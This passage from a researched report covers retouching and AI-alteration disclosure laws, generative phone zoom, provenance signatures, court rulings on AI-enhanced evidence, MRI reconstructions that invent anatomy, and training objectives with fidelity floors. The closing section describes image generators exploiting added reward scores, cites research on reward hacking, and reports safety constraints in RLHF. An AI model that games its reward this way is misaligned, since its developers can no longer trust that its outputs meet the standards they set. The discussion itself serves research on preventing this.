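In Israel the notice must take up at least 7 percent of the advertisement. In France it must read "Photographie retouchée", and an advertiser who omits it risks a fine of 37,500 euros, or up to 30 percent of the advertising cost. The French rule doesn't cover skin smoothing or teeth whitening, two of the changes that image editors made without being asked in Ilyosbekov's tests. Norway's law covers changes to skin and applies to influencers as well as companies.

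Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* reports on a new California law that requires advertisers to disclose when actors are generated with AI. The law isn't aimed at the retouching of real people.

The United Kingdom has no general requirement to label retouched advertisements. Its Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's self-regulatory body, asks whether an advertisement misleads people about the product. In July 2011 it ruled against two L'Oréal advertisements for foundation after complaints from Jo Swinson, a member of Parliament. One showed the model Christy Turlington, and L'Oréal acknowledged retouching the picture, including lightening her skin and reducing the shadows around her eyes. The ASA could not conclude that the picture showed what the foundation could really do. The other advertisement featured the actor Julia Roberts, whose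 contract prevented L'Oréal from showing the regulator the unretouched photograph. The ASA told the company not to run either advertisement again in the same form.

L'Oréal had to show that its pictures were fair and couldn't, although nobody had shown that the foundation worked less well than they suggested. The *Journal of Cell Biology* places a similar burden on authors, revoking acceptance if they can't produce their original data.

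The ASA's test depends on what the advertisement claims. In 2012 it objected to a L'Oréal moisturiser advertisement because retouching had made the actor Rachel Weisz's complexion look smoother and more even, but it rejected the complaint about her wrinkles. Smoothing a model's skin could therefore be misleading in an advertisement for foundation but acceptable in one for a watch. A labelling law treats both advertisements alike because it depends only on how the picture was altered.

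### Whether labels help viewers

Psychologists have tested labels, with mixed results, by showing women fashion pictures with or without a notice about digital alteration and then asking how they feel about their bodies. *Reality Check* (Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues, 2012) tested about 100 female students and found less body dissatisfaction among those who saw labelled pictures. *Disclaimer labels on fashion magazine advertisements* (2013), by largely the same researchers, found no overall benefit in two experiments with about 120 women each. In those experiments, women who often compared their appearance with others' felt worse about their bodies after seeing labels that detailed the alteration, possibly because the wording drew attention to particular body parts.

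These experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Each split its participants into three groups, so about 40 women saw each version. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones. A smaller effect could still matter across a whole country's advertising, but the experiments give legislators little reason to expect one.

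Body image is also a hard test for a label, because a woman may believe the label and still compare herself with the picture. Someone choosing a house mainly needs to know whether the picture is accurate, so a label could help them even if it did nothing for viewers of fashion advertisements.

### Property photographs in California

California's Assembly Bill 723 (archived as AGORA's *California AB 723*, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers brokers and salespeople who advertise property for sale, and anyone acting for them. If they use an image in which software has added, removed or changed something, they must say so conspicuously on or beside it and provide a link or QR code to the unaltered version. On websites they control, they can include the unaltered version in the listing instead of the link or QR code.

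The list of changes that need a label includes furniture, flooring, paint colour, landscaping, neighbouring buildings and views through windows. Agents may adjust lighting, white balance or exposure and straighten or crop the picture without a label, if the edits don't change how it represents the property. The law distinguishes content from tone much as newsrooms do, and the borderline cases are similar. A white balance adjustment that turned grey walls cream might need a label, since paint colour is on the list. The sky isn't on the list, but the list only gives examples.

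The Assembly approved the final version by 64 votes to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB723* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 723*, lists the California Association of Realtors as an opponent.

The law sets no specific penalty for a missing label. Gail Pellerin, who wrote the law, said the state's Department of Real Estate would deal with violations through its disciplinary process, according to the property news outlet The Real Deal (2026). A wilful violation of the state's real estate law is also a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to six months in jail, or both.

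The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (2026) warns agents that they may break the rule by failing to check AI-generated images, even if they didn't intend the alteration. Unintended alterations can easily happen. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2025* (2026) quotes DeAnn Wiley, an artist who compared a Detroit rental listing with the same house on Google Street View. She noticed that landlords were using AI to add furniture and that the software was also cleaning up the walls, paint and windows. If an agent labelled such a picture "virtually staged", a buyer would probably realise that the furniture had been added but assume that the walls were accurate.

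Many Californian agents must also follow a stricter private rule set by the California Regional Multiple Listing Service (CRMLS), which runs a shared database of homes for sale. Its *Digitally Altered Images FAQs* (2026) bars users from adding, removing or modifying any real part of a property, such as its flooring, cabinets or wall colour, even if they label the picture. They may add virtual furniture if they label the picture and place the original directly before or after it. SDAR, the San Diego estate agents' association, mentions an exception for changes that the seller will complete before the sale closes.

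A second state law extends the requirement to rentals from 1 January 2027. The text in CalMatters' *AB 2025* (2026) applies to any person who advertises a rental, including landlords who don't use an agent. It also covers images generated entirely by software. The landlord must label these but doesn't have to supply an original, since there is no original photograph.

A narrower bill in New South Wales, Australia, had passed the lower house by April 2026. According to the Californian committee, it would penalise people who fail to disclose alterations that would "mislead or deceive" a prospective renter. An agent there would have to judge whether an alteration would mislead renters, whereas an agent in California mostly has to know what the software changed.

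### Early figures on disclosure

The available figures suggest that most altered listing photographs carry no notice. Coraly, a company that sells services to estate agents, examined about 40,000 main listing photographs it collected between January and March 2026 from four large property sites, including Zillow and Redfin. Delozier (2026) reports in *Most AI-altered listings go undisclosed, California law bans it* that 10.8 percent showed signs of digital alteration, and that more than 90 percent of those had no visible disclosure on the image, in the caption or in the listing text.

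The study shows that few agents label altered pictures voluntarily, but it doesn't measure how often they break the law. The four sites list homes throughout the United States, and most states had no such law at the time. Coraly found little difference between Redfin, at 11.2 percent altered, and Zillow, at 11 percent. Real Estate News (2026) reports the company's caution that differences between sites may reflect the kinds of homes and agents on them rather than the sites' conduct.

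Consumer Reports, which supported the rental law, told the Assembly committee that misleading rental pictures were arguably already illegal in California, and it partly blamed a lack of enforcement. A specific labelling rule should be easier to enforce than a general ban on misleading people, because an inspector only has to show that someone altered an element and left out the notice. But the Department of Real Estate oversees about 434,000 licensees, and according to the listing service's guidance, its staff respond to a missing label by asking the user to correct it.

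Software could do some of this work. Zillow told Fortune (2026) that its virtual staging tool labels each picture and pairs it with the original. A program that adds the furniture already has the unaltered photograph, so supplying both takes almost no extra work. This doesn't help with pictures that agents edit elsewhere before uploading them.

### A label, the original or a ban

If an agent erases a utility pole from a photograph of a house and the law requires only a label, buyers learn that the picture was altered, but not whether the agent removed a pole or added a rug. Most labelled pictures may contain nothing worse than virtual furniture, in which case buyers could reasonably start ignoring the labels.

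Buyers who can open the original can find the pole for themselves, but they have to check each picture, and someone has to have kept the file. Irwin and colleagues could correct Neptune's colour more than thirty years after the flyby because Voyager's separate exposures still existed. Landlords often don't have their originals. In Bisnow's *The New Challenge For Apartment Managers* (2026), Jonas Bordo, who runs the rental site Dwellsy, says that nobody really keeps original photographs. Kevin Donnelly, who heads a property technology group, estimates that thousands of apartment communities in California will need new pictures, and calls the duty to produce originals "infeasible". His group has an interest in avoiding the cost, and much of the problem is temporary, since keeping a copy of each new photograph costs very little.

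A ban on *material deception* forbids alterations that mislead people about something likely to affect their decision. It can protect people who never read the label or open the link, including those who rent a home without visiting it. Bisnow puts such rentals at about 8 percent of leasing. Deciding what counts as material is difficult, since buyers may differ on whether the pole matters. CRMLS largely avoids the question for the property itself by banning changes to any real part of it, while the ASA decides case by case.

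Such a ban is much easier to enforce when the original image is available. The ASA could rule against the Julia Roberts advertisement without the original because L'Oréal had to justify the picture. A house buyer who suspects deception may have to prove it. Without the original, they might not discover the pole until they visit, and the agent can still say then that the picture had only minor retouching.

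## Phone cameras, court exhibits and medical scans: detail that was never recorded

A house buyer can find an erased utility pole by checking the agent's original photograph, because the camera recorded the pole. Some phones now add detail as they take a picture, so the earliest saved file already contains things that the sensor didn't record. MRI scanners can also add detail when they build an image from incomplete measurements. In these cases, comparing the picture with its original file may reveal nothing wrong. To find invented detail, someone has to test the software or keep the measurements from before it ran.

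### How a phone builds a photograph

For most photographs, a phone takes a quick burst of frames, lines them up and averages them. Random noise differs from frame to frame while the scene mostly stays the same, so averaging ten frames cuts the noise to about a third. Small hand movements also shift each frame by a fraction of a pixel, so together the frames sample points that a single frame would miss. The extra detail comes from light that reached the sensor, although the photograph combines several moments and someone who moved during the burst may look smeared.

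At very high zoom, this isn't enough. Suppose a phone has a 48-megapixel sensor behind a lens that magnifies five times, and the user zooms to 100 times. The phone crops to a twentieth of the image's width and height, which leaves 0.12 megapixels. A 12-megapixel picture needs 100 times as many pixels. Merging frames recovers some of the missing detail, but the software has to either leave the rest soft or invent it.

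At 30x zoom and above, Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in August 2025, runs a diffusion model that redraws the picture with sharper detail, some of which the camera never recorded. Google designed the feature not to alter people, and the phone also saves a version without the generative step. World Press Photo, which bans AI enlargement, could compare the two. If a phone saved only the redrawn version, the contest's analysts would have nothing to compare it with, because the same model would also have redrawn the consecutive frames they request.

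### The blurred moon

In March 2023 the Reddit user ibreakphotos showed how to test a phone without access to its software. According to PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023), the user blurred a picture of the moon until the detail was gone, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with a Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra. The phone produced a much sharper moon. It could not have recovered the detail by merging frames, because the detail was missing from the screen in every frame.

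Samsung says that when its Scene Optimiser feature recognises the moon, as it has since the Galaxy S21, it applies a "detail enhancement engine" that uses deep learning. MobileSyrup reported that the phone also combines more than ten images at 25 times zoom or higher. According to TechRadar's *Samsung denies that its S23 Ultra Space Zoom moon photos are fake*, the company denied simply laying stored detail over the picture. Samsung also promised to reduce "potential confusion" between photographing the real moon and photographing an image of it.

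The reviewer for Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* and more than half a dozen colleagues tried to repeat the result with the same blurred image, and at best got a slightly less blurry moon. The engine starts only when the phone recognises a moon, so differences in distance, brightness or zoom might explain the different results. In its description, Samsung confirms that a trained model adds to the picture, but doesn't say how much.

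The moon is an unusually safe subject for invented detail. The same side always faces Earth, so craters learned from other photographs will usually be in the right place. The picture can therefore be faithful to the moon even though it shows detail the sensor never recorded. Invented detail is riskier on a distant number plate, because software can't work out the digits on a particular plate from what plates generally look like.

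### Signed records

One way to deal with a missing original is for the camera to sign a statement about how it made the picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed in 2021, publishes a standard for such statements. Pixel 10 phones follow this standard.

When the camera saves a photograph, it writes a *manifest*, a list of claims such as which device took the picture and whether generative AI contributed. In the manifest, the camera includes a *hash*, a short code it calculates from the image data that would almost certainly change if the data changed. It then signs the manifest with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates the hash to check that the image is the same, and uses a public certificate to check who signed. If someone edits the picture in a program that follows the standard, the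 program adds its own manifest, which lists the edits and refers to the earlier one. This is close to the record of changes that Campbell wanted photographers to supply, except that software writes it.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the picture is accurate. A camera pointed at a blurred moon on a monitor would sign the result as an ordinary photograph. The phone also signs after its own processing, so the signature covers any detail that the processing invented. The manifest can record that AI contributed, but it needn't identify the affected pixels or include the picture before AI altered it.

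The record is also easy to lose. Screenshots don't include it, and many websites remove it when they compress an upload, so a photograph without a record may still be genuine.

### An AI watermark on a family photograph

A watermark in the pixels survives copying better than an attached record. Google's SynthID changes pixel values across an image in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. OpenAI's image tools now use it too.

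On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a California congressman, posted a photograph of a football game he was watching on television with his father. Lead Stories ran the photograph through OpenAI's verification tool, which found a SynthID watermark and indicated that OpenAI's software had created the image (*AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring*, 2026). The next day Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photographs in the room for privacy. He posted another version with those photographs blocked out. The tool found no watermark in that version, and a separate detector rated it unlikely to contain AI-generated content.

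The watermark correctly showed that the picture had passed through an OpenAI tool, but it would have been there whether Khanna had blurred a few frames on the wall or fabricated the whole scene. People who saw the picture wanted to know which he had done, and they could find out only by comparing the two versions. The second version hides exactly the areas Khanna said he had changed, so the comparison can't confirm that he blurred them. It can show whether the rest of the room was altered, which matters because AI editors often change parts of a picture that nobody asked them to change.

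### Washington v. Puloka

A court needs to know more than that someone used AI on a video, because jurors may convict or acquit based on a detail in it. In March 2024, a King County trial judge in *State of Washington v. Puloka* had to decide whether jurors could see a video that AI software had sharpened. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* describes the ruling as apparently the first on the question.

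The state charged Joshua Puloka with three murders over a shooting in 2021, and he claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone. The original video, already in evidence, was blurry and low-resolution. The defence's expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, was a filmmaker with no forensic training. According to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, he enhanced seven videos with at least one AI tool, and the defence planned to use at least this one. He enlarged and sharpened it with software from Topaz Labs, then processed it further in an Adobe program. He didn't know what videos the makers of the Topaz software had trained it on or whether it used generative AI.

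The state's expert, certified forensic video analyst Grant Fredericks, testified that the software had produced about sixteen times as many pixels as the original contained, added and removed information, and altered shapes and colours. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames, and analysts normally check which is which before relying on a small detail. Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka* reports that the enhancement made this check impossible.

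The number of added pixels was a weaker objection than it sounds, because the enlargement methods that Fredericks accepted would add just as many. The simplest, nearest neighbour, turns each pixel into a four-by-four block of the same colour, so the picture gets bigger without looking any sharper. Bilinear and bicubic interpolation blend neighbouring pixels by a fixed formula. These methods calculate every new pixel from the recording alone, and another analyst can repeat the calculation. But the Topaz software also drew on patterns from other videos, and nobody in the courtroom could say which ones.

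The judge applied the *Frye* test, which a federal court set out in 1923 and Washington still uses. It requires a party offering evidence from a novel scientific technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The judge took that community to be forensic video analysts, not film editors, who use such software routinely. She found that the analysts had not peer-reviewed the tools, could not reproduce their results and did not generally accept them. The defence offered no published research or appellate ruling approving the method.

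The judge also found that the enhanced video was neither reliable nor helpful to the jury, and Washington's rules require expert evidence to be both. Another ground for excluding it was that the risk of prejudice or confusion substantially outweighed its value. The judge wrote that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and arguing over the software could have become a trial within the trial. Topaz Labs advised against using its AI for forensic or legal purposes.

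The jury saw only the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024. Resch wrote *When AI Invents the Pixels* for defence lawyers, who are more likely to face enhanced video from prosecutors, and found no published American decision up to the end of 2025 that approved generative enhancement of trial video. Resch cites the 2024 proof that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty of a restoration, and argues that an enhanced video isn't a legal *duplicate*. Federal rules usually admit a duplicate as readily as the original, but a duplicate must be a copy that "accurately reproduces the original". Brightening usually passes that test and generative enlargement doesn't, so whoever offers an enlarged video should have to defend the software.

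*Puloka* is a strong precedent for keeping the recording and excluding the improved copy, though as a trial court's ruling it doesn't bind other courts. It would help much less if a phone had invented detail while filming, because the sharpened version would be the original and nobody would have a plainer recording. The court also gave more weight to whether experts accept a method and can repeat it than to how often the method is wrong, even though a repeatable method can be wrong every time.

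### Later rulings and proposed rules

Some courts have had to judge a video without an original. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes one such case, *State v. Amyda*. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her in her sleep, and police never found the device that recorded it. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The Iowa Supreme Court held that this was enough to let a jury consider the video. The defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

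The court relied on facts outside the file, as World Press Photo's researchers do when they check a caption. This method works when a witness knows a room or a tattoo well. It would be less reliable if someone had enhanced the video, since Resch lists tattoos that change shape between frames as a common sign of AI enhancement.

In an Arizona case, the family of Christopher Pelkey, whom Gabriel Horcasitas shot dead in 2021, used AI to create a video likeness of him that addressed the judge before sentencing. Everyone knew the video was artificial. The judge sentenced Horcasitas to ten years for manslaughter. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reported in October 2026 that the Arizona Court of Appeals had ordered a new sentencing because the video wasn't reliable. The court also found that it carried "undue emotional weight", according to Gault (2026),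 in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*. Disclosure didn't solve either problem, because no record exists of what Pelkey would have said, and people can be moved by a speech they know is synthetic.

American courts still lack clear and consistent guidelines for storing, presenting and using video evidence, according to the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder. A federal committee has drafted two rules on AI evidence but has adopted neither. The first, Rule 707, would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. The output would have to meet the same standard of reliability as an expert witness's testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May, and the revised version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works.

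Under the committee's notes on this draft, courts could accept output from software that nobody can fully explain, if an expert can show how its makers trained it and validation studies show a low error rate. A company could measure that rate by running its software on deliberately degraded recordings, as restoration researchers do, and counting the false details. The measured rate could then matter more than it did in *Puloka*. Judges should also consider, according to the notes, whether the tests resembled the case, so good results on daylight scenes would be weak evidence that the software is reliable on footage of a dark car park.

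The second draft, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely authentic than not, a stricter test than usual. The Iowa court's ruling is consistent with the first step. The words "in part" might cover a photograph from a phone with generative zoom, though the committee wrote the draft with deliberate fakes in mind.

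Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee saw no need yet for the deepfake rule, partly because only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported dealing with the issue. In June 2026 its parent committee sent Rule 707 back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could become a serious problem for American courts. The small number of known cases doesn't settle whether the companies are right, since a convincing fake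 might never be detected.

### Building a scan from incomplete data

Doctors have a much better reason than phone owners to accept a picture that software has partly filled in. An MRI scanner records its measurements line by line at a fixed rate, so a full scan is slow. Slow scans are uncomfortable for patients, any movement can blur the image, and fewer people can use each machine. Recording only a quarter of the lines, called fourfold (4X) acceleration, makes the recording about four times faster, and software fills in the rest.

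The lines don't correspond to rows of the picture. Each holds information about stripe patterns of particular widths and directions that, added together, make up the image. Leaving aside some complications, the recorded data are

$$y = MFx + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the true image, $F$ is the Fourier transform that splits it into stripe patterns, $M$ keeps only the recorded lines, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Now let $h$ be any picture made entirely of patterns that the scanner skipped. Then $MFh = 0$, so the images $x$ and $x + h$ would give identical data. Software can match every measurement exactly and still add $h$, which might look like a blood vessel. Real scanners narrow the possibilities by using several receiver coils in different positions, but at high acceleration some remain.

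*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that tested how well neural networks choose among those possibilities. The organisers took complete brain scans, deleted most of the lines and asked teams to reconstruct the images. They held back the full data for 894 scans and scored the entries with SSIM, the measure of local structure that enlargement researchers also use. Six radiologists then compared the three best entries in each part of the contest with the complete scans, using six cases per part. The radiologists ranked the entries by how well they showed disease and rated image quality from 1 (best) to 4, where 3 meant that a fault would affect diagnosis.

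| Part of the contest | SSIM of the three finalists | Rating for artifacts | Rating for sharpness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4X, same make of scanner as in training | 0.959–0.964 | 1.53–1.81 | 1.53–1.97 |
| 8X, same make of scanner as in training | 0.942–0.952 | 1.67–1.92 | 1.89–2.72 |
| 4X, other makes of scanner | 0.913–0.940 | 1.42–3.08 | 1.83–2.86 |

At 4X, radiologists sometimes struggled to see any important difference between the finalists. At 8X, several said that none of the images would be acceptable, although SSIM had fallen by less than 0.02. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best average rank from radiologists, so the score could usually identify the best of the three entries, but it didn't show whether any of them was safe to use.

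Some entries contained invented anatomy. One 4X reconstruction showed a false vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An 8X reconstruction had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and one from another make of scanner showed a false groove or vessel. In other cases the software made an abnormality look normal. All the examples had high SSIM scores, which is unsurprising because the score is an average over the whole image, and a false vessel 3 pixels wide and 40 long covers about 0.1 percent of an image 320 pixels square.

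The finalists all trained on SSIM or a closely related mixture of accuracy measures, and most also built in checks against the recorded lines. None trained for appeal or against a judge of realism. Removing appeal from the reward therefore does not eliminate invented detail. The contest had too few cases to estimate how often invented detail occurs, and these 2020 systems are now old.

### Adding and removing tumours

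Training for realism adds a further risk if the training pictures have the wrong mix of patients. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* by converting brain MRIs from one type, FLAIR, to another, T1. Their main method was CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections of pictures. One network converts the images, and a second is trained to distinguish the results from real T1 images. This training can make the outputs resemble the T1 collection as a whole, even if it changes an individual patient's scan.

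The researchers held the share of images with tumours at half for FLAIR and varied it from 0 to 100 percent in eleven steps for T1. They repeated this for two other methods that used matched pairs, training 33 models in all. They then used a separate network to check the converted versions of 300 new images for tumours.

When a larger share of the T1 training images showed tumours, a larger share of the images converted by CycleGAN appeared to show them too. A model trained on only healthy T1 images removed tumours, and one trained on only diseased images added them. CycleGAN also trains a second network to convert each picture back, which should discourage such changes, but the first network can encode the information needed to reverse the conversion in the converted picture, where a doctor wouldn't notice it.

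The simplest method, which minimized the average pixel error between matched pairs, was the least affected by the mix. It failed clearly only when its training data contained no tumours. This fits the conflict between accuracy and realism, because pixel error penalizes a missing tumour in each patient, while a test of the whole collection may reward the omission.

Cohen, Luck and Honari called their example a caricature. They used synthetic scans and extreme mixtures, and their tumour-detecting network was only 80 percent accurate. They were also converting complete images rather than filling in a fast scan. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but it is little evidence of how often such errors occur in hospitals. The problem extends beyond that method, since *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) lists differences between training scans and later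 patients as one cause of invented features in reconstruction.

### When a faster scan is good enough

The same research also supports moderate acceleration. Muckley and colleagues cite a study of knee scans which found 4X reconstructions *clinically interchangeable* with standard ones. Two radiologists who read the same standard scan will sometimes disagree, and the faster scan counts as interchangeable if giving it to one of them doesn't make them disagree noticeably more often. The test measures what the doctor concludes, so harmless differences in texture don't count against the faster scan. A result for knees at 4X doesn't automatically apply to brains, and certainly not to 8X.

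In the United States, companies usually bring reconstruction software to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration that it is as safe and effective as a product already on sale. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results for relevant subgroups. Such testing addresses the kind of mismatch that caused problems with tumours and unfamiliar scanners, but it gives less protection against a rare false vessel, which may not appear in any test case.

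Iagaru and colleagues' estimate of the largest possible false detail could help, because it doesn't depend on a rare error turning up in a test. Hospitals could also keep the raw measurements, which scanners usually discard once the image is ready. A radiologist who doubted a small vessel could then have different software reconstruct the image from them, although the measurements aren't themselves an untouched picture. If the vessel disappeared, the next step would be a slower scan that records the missing lines.

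## What the professional rules suggest for training objectives

A news photography contest disqualifies a picture, however good it looks, if the photographer has erased a bystander. A training objective that uses a weighted sum of appeal and fidelity instead lets higher appeal make up for lower fidelity. Professional practice suggests several ways to prevent this. Researchers have tested some of them on image and language models for their own reasons, and the parallels with newsrooms and journals are this report's inference.

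### Weights and floors

Suppose output A scores 0.9 for appeal and 0.6 for fidelity, while output B scores 0.6 for appeal and 0.85 for fidelity. A ranks higher if the two scores are weighted equally, with an average of 0.75 to B's 0.725. But if outputs must score at least 0.8 for fidelity, A is ineligible and B is chosen.

A developer who wanted B could also get it by putting more than about 55 percent of the weight on fidelity. That works only until the generator finds other outputs. Add C, which is very attractive and falls just short of the floor, and D, which is accurate but dull:

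| Output | Appeal | Fidelity | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Floor of 0.8, then appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.630 | Rejected |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.825 | 0.60 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.895 | 0.811 | Rejected |
| D | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.840 | 0.30 |

B does not score highest of these four under any pair of weights. C scores highest if fidelity has less than about 86 percent of the weight, and D does if it has more. A fidelity weight high enough to exclude C also keeps rewarding accuracy beyond the level the developer needs, even when the extra accuracy reduces appeal.

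The usual way to write a minimum into training is as a constraint on the average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[A(x,c)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[F(x,c)] \ge f$$

Here $A$ and $F$ are the appeal and fidelity scores, $f$ is the required level, and the middle term is the familiar penalty for drifting from the starting model. The *Lagrangian* turns the constraint into a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for falling short:

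$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[A(x,c)] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[F(x,c)] - f) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Training adjusts the generator to increase $L$, raises $\lambda$ while average fidelity is below $f$, and lowers it again once fidelity is above.

Once $\lambda$ is fixed, $\lambda f$ is a constant, so the generator is maximizing a weighted sum, $A + \lambda F$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proves for language models that the best policy at a fixed $\lambda$ is the starting model reweighted by the combined score, as in ordinary reward training. Finding $\lambda$ then takes only a one-dimensional search. It is convenient for the developer to state the level $f$ and let the procedure find the weight, but choosing that weight directly would give the same result.

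However, the professions don't set their limits on an average. A generator that produced C nine times in ten and D once would have an average fidelity of 0.801. It would satisfy the constraint, although 90 percent of its outputs fell below 0.8. No picture editor would accept nine doctored photographs because the tenth was especially accurate. A floor on each output requires $F(x,c) \ge f$ for every image, and the best policy becomes

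$$\pi^*(x \mid c) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_0(x \mid c)\, e^{A(x,c)/\beta} & \text{if } F(x,c) \ge f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a weighted sum, an output below the floor always keeps some probability, and it keeps more if it is attractive.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, measured the difference in language models, with safety in place of fidelity. A cost model scores each answer, and any score above zero counts as unsafe. If two answers score −10 and +5, their average of −2.5 meets the limit even though the second is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". Their method counts every safe answer as zero, so a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one.

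With a constraint on average cost, a small Llama model reached an average of −6.92, well within the limit, but only 76.7 percent of its answers were safe. With penalties on each answer, 91.5 percent were safe. The stricter method also raised the model's helpfulness score by 0.16, while the average constraint lowered it by 1.20.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue against limits on every sample because training would focus on the worst violation and become brittle. They penalize the model only when its average cost exceeds the limit, and prove that the average excess stays below $\epsilon$ if the penalty weight is at least the maximum reward divided by $\epsilon$. With rewards of at most 1 and a tolerated excess of 0.05, the guarantee requires a weight of at least 20. In practice they use a moderate fixed weight without that guarantee.

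Peng and colleagues' results suggest that training with a penalty on each output can be stable, but 8.5 percent of the answers still failed. A floor in a training objective therefore strongly discourages failures but does not prevent them all. A developer who needs every output to pass has to check each one before release, as a contest does. Even an average constraint may not hold after training, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee. The same choice arises for image generators, where *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) distinguishes methods that restrict every sample from those that restrict the average.

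Enforcing a minimum standard also requires a different kind of reward model. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. Pandit and colleagues show that such a model can rate a harmless answer as unsafe only because the training data paired that answer with even safer ones. They trained a cost model on safe and unsafe labels, and its classifications matched human ones about 92 percent of the time. For images, raters would have to say whether a picture is accurate enough, rather than which of two pictures is more accurate.

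### Gates and vetoes

A *gated* reward builds the floor into the score. In the version Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *GDPO*, one reward counts only when another has reached a set threshold. They found that when one goal is much easier than the other, a language model often pursues the easy one regardless of how the two are weighted. Models trained with a gate did better on the prioritized goal than models trained with only a larger weight on it. Appeal is probably the easier goal for an image generator, which can raise its appeal score with brighter colours but has to learn to count to draw the right number of boats.

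*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* applies a gate to images, and its formula shows how much appeal can count above the floor. The reward is

$$R = e^{\Delta a} \cdot \text{CLIP}(c, y) \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{CLIP}(c, y) > \phi]$$

where $\Delta a$ is the gain in aesthetic score over an image made from the original prompt, CLIP measures how well the image $y$ matches the prompt, and the last factor is 1 above the threshold $\phi$ and 0 below it. An extra aesthetic point multiplies the reward by 2.72. If two images pass with matches of 0.30 and 0.33, and the first is one point more attractive, it earns almost two and a half times as much.

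Under this design, the generator may learn nothing from a difficult prompt. If every image in a group falls below the threshold, they all score zero and none has an advantage. Keeping the fidelity score in the total solves this. If the reward is $F$, plus appeal only for images that meet the threshold, A earns 0.6 and B earns 1.45, and a failing image with a fidelity of 0.7 still earns more than one with 0.6. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a different kind of gate for models that reason about images, which halts updates on samples where the model's perception failed.

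The most detailed image experiments come from Ban and colleagues at Arena, who trained the open generator FLUX.2-dev. They combined three scores: human preference, the yes-or-no checklist for what the prompt requires, and a second checklist for things that shouldn't be there. They also wrote detectors for two faults they had seen in training, garbled text and a drift towards photographic style. Two AI judges compared the results with the starting model's images:

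| Reward | Win rate, Gemini-3.5-flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus the second checklist on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| The same, with the second checklist only on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.2% |
| The same, plus detectors as an extra score | 52.6% | 47.3% |
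| The same, with detectors as a veto instead | 63.5% | 56.7% |

The last two rows come closest to testing disqualification. When the detectors were used as an extra score, every image that passed earned a reward, which gave the generator a new target to exploit. When they were used as a veto, finding a fault cancelled any positive preference reward, and passing added nothing. A journal works the same way, since a clean figure doesn't count towards acceptance. The veto outperformed the extra score by 9 to 17 points across both judges and two preference models.

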